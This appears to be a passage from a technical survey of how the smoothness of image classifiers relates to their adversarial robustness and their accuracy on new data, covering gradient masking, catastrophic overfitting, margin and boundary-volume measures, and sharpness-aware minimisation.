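They cautioned that these signs might not catch every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, later produced a defence that passed the test even though its apparent robustness came from masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which makes a pass-or-fail result even less informative.

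A masked loss can also look rough. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the loss of a recent defence and found it full of spikes. Turning off the defence's randomness made the surface much smoother but left a dip that could trap a gradient attack. Two existing tests would have revealed the problem before the defence's original evaluation appeared.

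By 2026, AutoAttack had become the usual minimum test of robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) traces AutoAttack's popularity to a 2019 checklist that asked researchers to adapt attacks to each defence, use several kinds of attack, and check that the attacks had converged. Because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, it can't adapt to each defence. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, still calls reliable evaluation "contested and evolving". It cites evidence that even TRADES, a well-established variant of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings.

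### Catastrophic overfitting

Masking can also appear unintentionally partway through training. Multi-step adversarial training is slow because it runs PGD on every batch, so many researchers train on FGSM perturbations, which take one step to compute. Some of these runs undergo catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to PGD falls to almost nothing within a single pass through the data while the network remains robust to FGSM.

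FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within the limit. Training on FGSM examples is meant to move the boundary away, but a network can also lower its training loss by bending F so that the single step lands on a point it still classifies correctly. Suppose that F along the FGSM direction is 1 − 6t + 6t², with the limit at t = 1. FGSM steps straight to t = 1, where F is 1 and the network's answer is correct, so it misses the error at t = 0.5, where F is −0.5.

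Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured this bending with gradient alignment, the average over images of

cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η)),

where each entry of η is random and lies between −ε and ε. Alignment is 1 if the gradient points the same way throughout the permitted region, and close to 0 if gradients at nearby points are almost perpendicular. A cosine ignores length, so in a two-class network confidence has no effect on it, as long as the gradients don't round to zero.

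They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and a limit of 8/255. The collapse came around the 23rd pass through the data.

| Measured on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Anyone testing with FGSM alone would have concluded that robustness had doubled. Gradient alignment gave the correct warning.

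Andriushchenko and Flammarion also produced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, so a small random change to the image switched on many of its ReLU neurons. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty on low gradient alignment to FGSM training. It prevented the collapse at every limit they tested on CIFAR-10, but training took about three times as long. An earlier remedy, starting FGSM from a random point, only raised the largest workable limit from 6/255 to 9/255. The random start seems to help mainly by making perturbations shorter on average. With a limit of 8/255 and early stopping, FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% with the random start.

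GradAlign's success suggests that keeping the loss nearly linear is enough to prevent the collapse. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) reached a similar view using a simple network, but found that high linearity isn't necessary. A penalty's success may depend heavily on how it measures linearity. In public benchmark results cited in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026), GradAlign averaged 48.0% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. ELLE, which penalises the gradient-free version of local linearity error, averaged 32.5% with a standard deviation of 25.3 points, a spread that suggests at least one run collapsed.

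*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers another explanation of the collapse. It compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted pattern. In this explanation, the network overfits to the FGSM perturbation as if it were that pattern.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient that creates the perturbation with the gradient at the perturbed image. Single-step training already computes nearly everything this needs, so the measure adds almost no computation. In the paper's CIFAR-10 run, both this measure and gradient alignment began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

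Pan found a longer warning by tracking the cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack. The cosine fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed. Measurements taken once per pass through the data gave no reliable warning. In the 100 batches that contained the collapse, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%, while accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%. After the collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack was still 86%.

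Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average when robust accuracy on a held-out set of images drops sharply. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs with this safeguard collapsed, but half of the runs without it did. The held-out check can still fail. In one collapsed run, PGD accuracy stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared.

The problem also occurs with larger images. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin transformer on ImageNet using FGSM with a random start, and it collapsed after about 43 epochs. By epoch 57, its accuracy was 52% under FGSM but 9.8% under 100-step PGD.

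High alignment is a poor measure of robustness, although low alignment is a good warning of collapse. A linear classifier has perfect alignment no matter how close its boundary is to the data. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) compared gradients at successive PGD steps in small networks trained on pictures of clothing. Adversarially trained networks had similar alignment even when their robust accuracies differed substantially.

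### Checking a smoothness measurement

The simplest check is to differentiate the logit differences as well as the loss. In the one-dimensional example, the slope of F is k, and dividing F by its slope gives the correct margin of 1 in every row. A tiny loss gradient alongside a steep F is a sign that the loss gradient is small because the model is confident.

The choice of function also affects attacks. Croce and Hein designed an attack loss that divides the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit by the gap between the first- and third-highest logits, so rescaling the logits does not change the loss. Across 43 networks trained to resist l∞ attacks, their version of PGD gave an average robust accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with this loss.

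A second check is to vary the radius. Teymourian and colleagues tested a collapsed network trained at a fixed limit of 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply when FGSM used a step of 2/255, but was high again at 6/255. True robust accuracy can't rise as the limit grows, because a limit of 6/255 also permits every perturbation allowed at 2/255.

Smoothness also needs to be measured away from the images, because two networks can look alike at the images and differ farther out. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained one Swin-B network with a gradient penalty and another with adversarial training. The two had almost the same average gradient norm and normalised curvature at the images, but the adversarially trained network was more robust. Over perturbations of up to 4/255, the average local linearity error was more than twice as large for the gradient-penalty network. Its gradient and curvature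 also grew faster along the path of an attack.

Measuring the slope at boundary points keeps the model's confidence from hiding it. The distance from an image to its boundary point also gives an upper limit on the margin. These distances are worth reporting as a distribution, because an average can hide very vulnerable images. Li and Spratling (2025), in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness*, found that an attack within the perturbation limit used in training succeeded on about 20% of an adversarially trained network's own CIFAR-10 training images. For about 14% of the images, no perturbation of any size in the attack's direction changed the network's answer.

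Finally, the results should agree with those of attacks that need no gradients. AutoAttack's Square Attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that bring the network closer to an error. Andriushchenko (2024) reports in *Understanding generalization and robustness in modern deep learning* that it can be more accurate than attacks with full access to the network. If Square Attack succeeds where a well-tuned gradient attack fails, gradient masking is the likely reason. If it fails, that is weaker evidence against masking, because random search is usually less efficient than following a useful gradient.

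This check is especially important with a gradient penalty, because a network could satisfy the penalty by masking its gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues therefore attacked their gradient-penalty network with perturbations computed on the adversarially trained one, which don't depend on the gradient-penalty network's own gradients. Its accuracy was 63.6% under this attack and 54% under PGD using its own gradients. If those gradients had been badly masked, the perturbations from the other network would probably have lowered accuracy more. The full AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, lowered accuracy to 51.6%, and doubling the number of steps in its gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by 0.02 points.

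## Whether smoothness predicts accuracy on new data

Ordinary networks can classify new images accurately even though an attacker can fool them on almost every one, so a network can be accurate when its decision boundary runs close to the data. Smoothness could still help predict which of two networks will be more accurate, and researchers have tested this on thousands of networks.

### Simple functions and the space between training points

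The usual form of Occam's razor, which favours models with fewer parameters, works badly for neural networks. Novak and colleagues trained 2,160 networks until they classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The network with the best accuracy on new images had about 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Novak and colleagues proposed judging simplicity by sensitivity to the input instead of by the number of parameters.

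Smoothness can also guarantee accuracy on new data. Suppose F has a Lipschitz constant of K, and every new image lies within a distance h of a training image of the same class. If F is greater than Kh at every training image, the network classifies every new image correctly. But h shrinks slowly as the training set grows. If the images fill a d-dimensional space, halving h takes about 2ᵈ times as many images. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension of ImageNet, so halving h would take about a trillion times as many images.

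Measurements at the training points can't reveal what the network does in the gaps between them. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, prove this by starting from any network F(w, z), where w is the list of weights and z is the input, and building another:

F̃(w, z) = F(w, z) + ψ(z)φ(w).

The function ψ and its gradient are zero at every training input, but ψ is not zero at a chosen test input. The function φ depends only on the weights, and its value differs between the start and end of training. The added term is zero at the training inputs for any weights, so it doesn't affect the loss or the loss's derivatives with respect to the weights. Both networks therefore go through the same sequence of weights during training. Their input gradients at the training inputs are also equal, but their outputs at the test input change by different amounts.

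For example, let the training inputs be whole numbers and let ψ(z) = sin²(πz). The added term and its slope are zero at every whole number, but at z = 0.5 the output shifts by the full value of φ. With sin⁴(πz), the second derivatives at the training inputs also match, so measuring curvature there would not reveal the difference either.

Nobody would train the altered network in practice. The theorem shows only that a prediction about new data needs some assumption about the function between the training points. The assumption has to limit how large the derivatives get. Requiring derivatives of every order to exist is not enough, because both networks have them.

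Litman and Guo prove a bound for networks with m well-behaved derivatives on d-dimensional data, provided that m is greater than d/2. The part of the test output's change that the training points leave undetermined shrinks at least as fast as n^(−(m/d − ½)), where n is the number of training points. Gradients and Hessians describe only the first two derivatives, which would be enough for at most three dimensions. With d = 40 and m = 21, halving the bound would take about a trillion times as many training points. Litman and Guo acknowledge that the result is most informative for low-dimensional data, so experiments are needed to determine whether smoothness predicts accuracy on photographs.

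### Jacobian norms across thousands of networks

The largest early experiment, by Novak and colleagues in 2018, supported the link. They trained fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer, on four image datasets. They varied the width, depth, activation function, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, and kept only networks that classified all or nearly all of their training images correctly. On every dataset, networks whose class probabilities had a smaller average Jacobian norm at the test images tended to have a smaller generalisation gap.

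They also compared pairs of networks that differed in a single setting. The gap was smaller with correct labels than with random ones, with shifted copies of the training images than without them, with ReLU activations than with activations that level off at both ends, and with small batches than with batches containing the whole training set. In every comparison, the setting with the smaller gap also had the lower Jacobian norm.

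In a two-class network, however, the factor p(1 − p) makes the Jacobian of the class probabilities depend on confidence as well as steepness. Suppose the logit difference F is equally steep everywhere in two networks. The first network has 5% of its test images on the boundary, the second has 20%, and the remaining images in both are at F = 5. The second network's average Jacobian norm is about three times as large, and it will probably make more mistakes, because images near the boundary are the easiest to get wrong. In this example, the Jacobian norm predicts accuracy even though F is equally steep in both networks.

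Novak and colleagues found that the Jacobian of the logits predicted test performance less well, which suggests that part of the predictive power came from confidence. Among individual images, those with the largest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. Confidence could also explain these small norms, because a network that is confidently wrong has a p close to zero, which makes p(1 − p) tiny.

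They also tried a rough stand-in for curvature, the number of times neurons switched on or off along a path through shifted copies of an image. This count usually fell along with the gap when only one setting changed, but it was not a useful predictor across networks of different sizes because larger networks have more neurons to switch.

### Tests that control for other causes

Flatness and accuracy can be correlated across many networks because one setting affects both. For example, if wider networks were both flatter and more accurate, flatness would predict accuracy even without affecting it. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) addressed this problem in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* by training more than 10,000 convolutional networks while systematically varying common settings. They tested more than 40 proposed predictors and reported surprising failures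 among them.

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes the contest that followed. Entrants received trained networks and their training data, but no test data, and had to rank the networks by generalisation gap. The score measured how much information the ranking gave about the gap beyond what the training settings gave, so a measure that added none would score zero.

The Jacobian norm, a baseline in *Fractal Dimension Generalization Measure* (Alexiev, 2020), scored close to zero, with 0.0094 on CIFAR-10 networks and 0.031 on SVHN networks. Alexiev's entry compared the complexity of each network's decision boundary with that of the boundary between classes in the training data. Its best scores were 0.041 and 0.020, so this direct measure of boundary complexity was also weak.

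Unlike the experiment of Novak and colleagues, the contest used convolutional networks and let entrants take measurements only at training images. All of the contest's networks had almost zero training loss, so they were confident at nearly every training image. This confidence would shrink the gradients of the probabilities and the loss in every network, so the gradients would provide little information about which networks would be uncertain on new images.

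### Margins in directions where images vary

*Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2024) tested margins on the contest's 550 networks, which are grouped into eight tasks. Margins predicted accuracy on new data well when restricted to a few directions, but plain margins predicted it poorly. The first-order margin might be expected to do better than a gradient alone, because dividing the logit difference by its gradient removes the overall scale of the scores.

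The method finds these directions with principal component analysis, which looks for the perpendicular directions along which the training images vary most. It keeps the first few and searches for the decision boundary only along combinations of them. If P projects a vector onto the chosen directions, the first-order estimate becomes

|F(x)|/‖P∇F(x)‖.

For example, suppose the images in a dataset vary along x₁ but hardly at all along x₂. One network has F = 2 at an image and a gradient of (1, 10), and another has F = 2 and a gradient of (2, 0.5). Their plain margins are about 0.20 and 0.97, so the second network looks safer. Along x₁ alone, the margins are 2 and 1, so the first looks safer. The first network is easy to attack because it is sensitive to x₂, but that sensitivity should cause few errors on new images, because they hardly vary along x₂ either.

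Mouton and colleagues improved the first-order estimate by repeating it in small steps, as DeepFool does, and averaged the result over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images. For the plain margin, they used the single-step estimate because it predicted accuracy better. They then ranked the networks by margin and by test accuracy, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

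| Networks trained on | Plain input margin | Constrained margin | Margin at the first hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| SVHN | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| CINIC-10, without batch normalisation | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Oxford Flowers | −0.14 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Oxford Pets | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −0.12 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
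| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.51 |

An average of 0.24 means the plain margin ranks about 62% of pairs of networks correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The constrained margin ranks about 83% correctly. Mouton and colleagues report that constrained margins also beat the contest's winning entry on the contest's own score, by 27.0 to 22.9 on the four tasks that decided the result. They had not used those tasks to develop the method.

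The search uses only three to eight directions for each dataset. When Mouton and colleagues switched to directions with less variation, the predictions became worse, and on one CIFAR-10 task the correlation turned negative. Widening the search to all directions gave the same result as the plain margin. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) repeated the comparison on two tasks and found that the leading directions also did much better than random principal components.

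The average distance to the boundary fell rapidly after the first few sets of directions. Mouton and colleagues suggest that networks are vulnerable to attack partly because their boundaries are close in directions ranked roughly 100th to 1,000th by variation. If so, the directions that matter most to an attacker are largely different from those that matter for accuracy on new images.

How well constrained margins predict accuracy depends on the network. On the first CIFAR-10 task, the relationship between margin and accuracy differed between networks with two convolutional layers and those with six, so comparing networks of different depths can be misleading. On CINIC-10, removing batch normalisation cut the correlation from 0.66 to 0.23. Adding directions raised the correlation for the networks without batch normalisation, but never above 0.4.

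### The volume of the boundary

Margins measure the distance to a decision boundary but not the boundary's size. A classifier that makes needless distinctions should have a boundary with many folds, which make it larger. Burfitt and colleagues tested whether networks with less boundary near the data are more accurate.

Burfitt and colleagues base their estimate on a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939 for the volume of a thin tube around a surface. If the tube extends a distance ε on each side, its volume is about 2ε times the surface's area. Curvature affects the volume only through smaller terms. For a sphere of radius 2 and a tube with ε = 0.1, the approximation is off by less than 0.1%. In higher dimensions, the counterpart of area is what they call the boundary volume.

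To estimate the share of a chosen region that the tube occupies, they draw 100,000 random points in the region and attack each one with FGSM, using an l∞ limit between 0.0003 and 0.003. The estimate is the share of points whose class changes. Its accuracy depends on the number of points rather than the number of dimensions, so the method is practical for images. Since FGSM can miss a nearby boundary, the true share may be higher.

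Burfitt and colleagues took measurements in two regions, one around the training images and one around boundary points on straight lines between training images of different classes. They discarded results for the whole input space because these were too noisy. Even the region around the training images reaches far from them, so the measurements describe the boundary around noisy versions of the images. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, each pixel value could move by up to 0.05, which puts a typical random point at an l2 distance of about 1.6 from the original image. For most other networks, the limit was 0.2.

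The experiment varied dropout in the last hidden layer from 0 to 0.5, with ten random initialisations at each rate. The MNIST networks were trained with two optimisers, SGD and Adam.

| Networks | Dropout with the best test accuracy | Volume near training images | Volume between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, MNIST, SGD | Highest tested | Falls throughout | Rises |
| Convolutional, MNIST, Adam | About 0.4 | Lowest at 0.3 | Mostly rises |
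| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 to 0.4 | Lowest near 0.3 | Rises slightly |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Lowest at 0.2 to 0.3 | Rises slightly |
| Fully connected, MNIST, SGD | About 0.1 | Lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | Falls |
| Fully connected, MNIST, Adam | About 0.1 | Lowest at 0.1 to 0.15 | Rises |
| Fully connected, Fashion-MNIST | Near the peak in volume between classes | Falls throughout | Rises, then falls |
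| Fully connected, CIFAR-10 | Peaks near 0.1, 0.25 and 0.35 | Rises and falls repeatedly | Lowest near the accuracy peaks |

In the convolutional networks, a smaller volume near the training images accompanied higher accuracy, at least for dropout rates up to the best one or just below it. The volume between classes was generally larger when accuracy was higher. The abstract's statement that boundary volume is "inversely proportional to classification accuracy" therefore fits only the volume near the training images, and only roughly.

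The pattern was unstable in the fully connected networks. Burfitt and colleagues point out that the best accuracy still occurred near a peak or a trough in one of the two volumes. This is weak evidence, because two noisy curves have many peaks and troughs that could match by chance. They also say they varied dropout in steps of 0.1, which would leave no measurements at 0.25 or 0.35, where two of the CIFAR-10 peaks lie.

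Dropout was the only training setting the researchers deliberately varied, but they usually trained longer at higher dropout rates. Anything else that dropout or longer training changes, such as confidence, could explain the pattern in the convolutional networks.

Converting between norms adds more uncertainty, because Weyl's formula uses l2 distances and FGSM uses l∞. Burfitt and colleagues argue that for a randomly oriented flat boundary, when the number of dimensions n is large, the l2 distance is close to 0.80 times the l∞ distance. This can't be right, because an l2 distance is never shorter than the corresponding l∞ distance. They left out a factor of √n, and the correct ratio for CIFAR-10 is about 44.

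If the ratio were constant, it would not affect comparisons between networks. But for a flat boundary, the ratio is the gradient's l1 norm divided by its l2 norm, which can range from 1 to about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. It is near 44 only if the gradient's entries resemble random draws from a normal distribution. If dropout spreads the gradient over more pixels or concentrates it on fewer, the measured volume can change while the true volume stays the same.

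Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021) draw a theoretical link between boundary geometry and accuracy in *Heating Up Decision Boundaries*. They imagine a particle that starts at a training image and moves at random, and compute the probability that it hits the boundary within a given time. This probability differs between a flat boundary at distance d and a cylinder of radius d around the image, although both have the same margin. They prove that lower hitting probabilities give tighter upper limits on the error on new data, especially if the boundary's geometry is well controlled. A tighter limit does not mean a lower error, so the result supports the intuition that smoother classifiers do better on new data but does not establish that the measure can rank real networks.

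### The curvature rate

Poschl looked beyond the second derivative in a small single-author study from November 2025. The curvature rate λ describes how fast the size of a function's nth derivative grows with n:

λ = lim sup (1/n) log ‖Dⁿf‖.

In experiments, Poschl estimates λ as the slope of a line fitted to the logarithms of the first few derivatives' sizes, usually up to the fourth. Multiplying f by a constant shifts every logarithm by the same amount and leaves the slope unchanged, so λ avoids one of the main problems with gradients.

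λ depends on the units of the input. For sin(ωx), each derivative adds a factor of ω, so λ is log ω. Changing pixel values from a 0 to 1 scale to a 0 to 255 scale lowers λ by log 255, or about 5.5. A negative λ therefore doesn't mean a function is smooth in any absolute sense, and values for different datasets are not comparable.

The definition also conflicts with the paper's claim that λ equals −log R, where R is the radius of convergence, the distance from zero within which a function's power series converges. For 1/(1 − x), R is 1, so the formula gives λ = 0. But the nth derivative at zero is n!, which grows faster than any exponential, so the definition gives infinity. The paper states both the formula and the infinite value. Dividing each derivative by n! before taking the logarithm would make the definition agree with the formula, but that would be a different measure.

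The experiments use only a few derivatives, so this conflict does not invalidate them, but it may explain why their estimates of λ keep changing as higher derivatives are included. On one task, Poschl's estimate rose from 1.39 with derivatives up to the third, to 1.63 with the fourth and 1.82 with the fifth.

That task was Two Moons, in which a network separates two interlocking crescents of points in a plane. Poschl trained 40 networks on clean labels. Their test error averaged 3.42% and had a correlation of −0.165 with λ, which is indistinguishable from zero in a sample of this size (p = 0.308).

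With 30% of the labels wrong, λ kept rising after the 15th pass through the data, although the test error had stopped improving. Poschl interprets this as the network bending to fit incorrect labels. A penalty on the second and third derivatives cut λ from 1.59 to 0.94, while the test error rose only slightly, from 32.25% to 32.47%. Much of the extra bending therefore seems to have had little effect on the test error.

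Poschl then pooled 120 networks trained with different amounts of label noise and fitted a line relating λ to test error. The slope was −0.285, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.320 to −0.256. Poschl writes that each unit increase in λ goes with about 0.29 percentage points more error, but a negative slope means less error. The size also looks wrong, because if errors are recorded as fractions, as they are in the paper's plot, the slope is 28.5 percentage points per unit. The slope is probably negative because networks trained on clean labels had both a higher λ and far fewer errors than those trained on noisy ones. Pooling them mixes the effect of λ with the effect of the noise.

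The MNIST experiment has the same weakness. Convolutional networks trained with 0%, 20% and 40% wrong labels had average λ near −3.0, −3.9 and −4.5, and their accuracy fell as the share of wrong labels rose. The correlation between λ and test error was −0.91. Poschl concludes that the networks with lower λ were too flat to fit the digits properly. But the label noise could have lowered both λ and accuracy, and the overall correlation does not show whether λ predicts accuracy among networks trained with the same share of wrong labels.

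### Fitting noisy labels smoothly

Wrong labels force a network to change its output over short distances, because similar inputs can carry different labels. Bubeck and Sellke proved a limit on how smooth a network can then be. Their theorem concerns a network with p weights that learns numerical labels from n examples with d input values each. Some of the variation in the labels is noise with variance σ², which no function of the input can predict. If the network's average squared error on the training data is at most σ² − η, it has fitted some of the noise, and its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

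(η/σ)√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. For an exact fit, η equals σ² and the bound becomes σ√(nd/p).

The proof starts with a fixed function that has Lipschitz constant K, and labels of +1 and −1 assigned at random. Under a condition called isoperimetry, which holds for high-dimensional normal distributions and for points spread evenly over a sphere, the function's values cluster tightly around their average. The function therefore can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others unless K is large. The chance that it fits all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/K²). A network with p weights of reasonable size can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. For one of them to be likely to fit, p must be at least about nd/K², so K must be at least about √(nd/p).

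For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 training images and d = 3,072 input values per image, √(nd/p) is about 55 for a network with p = 50,000 weights, 10 for one with 1.5 million and 1 for one with 154 million. These values assume that typical inputs have a length of about 1, so the ratios between them are more informative than the values. Fitting the data smoothly can take d times as many weights as fitting it without requiring smoothness.

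Bubeck and Sellke speculate that smooth, accurate networks for ImageNet would need at least 10 to 100 billion weights, which assumes an effective dimension of roughly a thousand or more. They also cite an estimate of 40, which would make nd, the number of training examples times the dimension, only about 560 million. They warn that the scale of the data affects which dimension is appropriate, so the theorem does not yet give a usable target for real images.

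The bound also depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a lower bound of order √(n/p) for any distribution of inputs, which leaves open whether about n weights are enough. Another bound for arbitrary distributions grows as n^(1/d) and does not involve p. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and 3,072 dimensions, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so this second bound barely restricts a network for images.

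These bounds describe how smooth a network could be, not whether a smoother network will be more accurate on new data. Training may not find the smoothest network. The bounds also limit the steepest slope anywhere in the input space, while most experiments average over images. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit all the data while its average squared gradient is exponentially small. They call the relationship between fitting, smoothness and error on new data a "fantastic open problem".

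More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, take up this problem for loss under attack. Let R be the training loss without an attack, and let the attacker move each input by up to ρ. They prove that the gap between test loss and training loss under attack is at least

σ² − (√R + Kρ)².

With σ² = 0.25, an exact fit and Kρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24. Lowering K raises this minimum, because a smooth network that has memorised noisy labels keeps a low training loss under attack, but no network can bring its test loss below the noise level. With no attack, ρ is zero and the gap is at least σ² for every exact fit, however smooth. Smoothness therefore can't remove the error caused by memorising noise, although it may limit how far that error spreads to neighbouring inputs.

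Experiments on network size are consistent with the idea that larger networks can memorise noise more smoothly. As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which the network can fit every training label. At that size, few settings of the weights fit the data, and the function may have to bend sharply to match the wrong labels. A larger network can fit the training labels in many more ways.

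*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) measured the norms of the loss's input Jacobian and Hessian at noisy training data. Both norms peaked at the interpolation threshold, then fell rapidly as the networks grew. Rising confidence could account for part of the fall, but the loss in neighbourhoods around the training points followed the same pattern. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) found this pattern in a lower bound on its networks' Lipschitz constants, and the bound correlated strongly with the double descent of the test error.

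### Why the results disagree

Label noise probably explains much of the disagreement. When networks fit all their labels and some labels are wrong, sharpness partly reflects how disruptively each network has memorised the errors, which also affects its accuracy. The double-descent experiments and the comparison of random with correct labels by Novak and colleagues both used such networks. Clean labels are less likely to make a network bend in harmful ways, and Poschl found no correlation on Two Moons. The MNIST result with noisy labels does not contradict this if, as Poschl believes, those networks underfitted their data, because a network that has not memorised the wrong labels doesn't have to bend around them.

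The effect of architecture varies between studies. The Jacobian norm predicted the generalisation gap in fully connected networks but not in the contest's convolutional networks, while boundary volume gave clearer results in convolutional networks. The studies also used different measures and applied them in different places, so architecture alone can't explain this difference.

The size and meaning of a smoothness measurement depend on where it is taken. Novak and colleagues followed a curve through three MNIST training images and found that the Jacobian norm dropped sharply near each image. The norm stayed roughly constant along random curves that passed far from the data. Measurements at test images are more informative than those at training images because training has not fixed the network's confidence on the test images. These measurements don't require labels, but anyone who has labels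 for the test images can measure accuracy directly. The constrained margin is more useful in this respect because it predicts accuracy from training images alone.

The training method can reverse the relationship between smoothness and accuracy. Adversarial training made the Swin-B far less steep, but also less accurate on unaltered images. A study that included both adversarially and conventionally trained networks could find that smoother networks are less accurate, even if smoother networks were more accurate within each group.

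Experiments that change smoothness directly give the best evidence about whether it affects accuracy, and most have found little effect. Srinivas and colleagues used a gradient penalty to train low-curvature networks that were much smoother than ordinary ones but almost exactly as accurate on unaltered images. Mouton and colleagues describe a similar result from 2018. Elsayed and colleagues trained networks to have larger margins, and the margins grew measurably, but test accuracy did not improve significantly.

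## Sharpness in the weights and smoothness in the inputs

Making networks smoother over their inputs has mostly left their accuracy on unaltered images unchanged, while flattening the training loss over the weights has improved it more often. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM, a training method that improved accuracy on new data for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and several fine-tuning tasks. SAM never perturbs images, so it can affect smoothness over the inputs only through the weights it produces.

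### Measuring and reducing weight sharpness

At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient with respect to the weights is zero, so the Hessian over the weights determines how fast the loss rises nearby. The largest rise within a distance ρ is about ½ρ²λ, where λ is the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. If every weight changes by independent random noise of standard deviation σ, the average rise is about ½σ² times the Hessian's trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues.

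Worst-case and average-case sharpness can rank networks differently. Suppose two networks have 1,000 weights each. The Hessian of the first network's loss has one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest are zero, while all 1,000 eigenvalues of the second's are 1. The first network is 100 times sharper in the worst case, but the second is ten times sharper on average.

Each SAM update lowers the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights in four steps:

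1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights for a batch of images.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ along this gradient, which raises the loss.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new weights.
4. Return to the original weights and update them with the new gradient.

Each step of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) takes two backward passes instead of one. SAM first moves the weights along the gradient, much as an FGSM attack moves the pixels, but it limits the size of the move in l2 norm. The method lowers the sum of the current loss and the sharpness, not the sharpness alone.

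### How the first layer links weights to inputs

The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, so changing those weights can have the same effect on the next layer as changing the input. In *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, Ma and Ying used this to connect the two kinds of gradient. Let W be the first layer's matrix and s the list of derivatives of F with respect to the entries of Wx. The backward pass gives

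∇_W F = sxᵀ and ∇ₓF = Wᵀs.

The size of sxᵀ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is exactly ‖s‖‖x‖. The length of Wᵀs is at most ‖W‖‖s‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Eliminating ‖s‖ gives

‖∇ₓF‖ ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) ‖∇_W F‖.

In the earlier two-neuron network, the rows of W are (2, −1) and (1, 1), and s is (3, 0) at the input (1, 1). The gradient with respect to W has size 4.24, ‖W‖ is 2.30, and ‖x‖ is 1.41. The inequality gives an upper bound of 6.91 on the length of the input gradient, which is actually 6.71.

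To relate input gradients to flatness, Ma and Ying assume the network is trained with squared error and fits every training example exactly. The trace of the weight Hessian then equals the average squared length of the output's gradient with respect to all the weights. The average squared input gradient over the training inputs is therefore at most the trace times ‖W‖²/min‖x‖², where min‖x‖ is the length of the shortest training input.

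The two gradients were also strongly correlated in experiments with a fully connected network trained on pictures of clothing and a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Large learning rates and small batches tended to make both gradients small.

The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a network at a sharp minimum can still be smooth over its inputs. A network at a flat minimum can also be steep over its inputs if ‖W‖ is large. The result covers only the training inputs. Ma and Ying extend it to the neighbourhoods of those inputs by assuming that the gradient with respect to the weights doesn't grow too fast when the weights change slightly. Their limit on the error for new data then requires nearly every new input to lie close to a training input, which is hard to satisfy in high dimensions.

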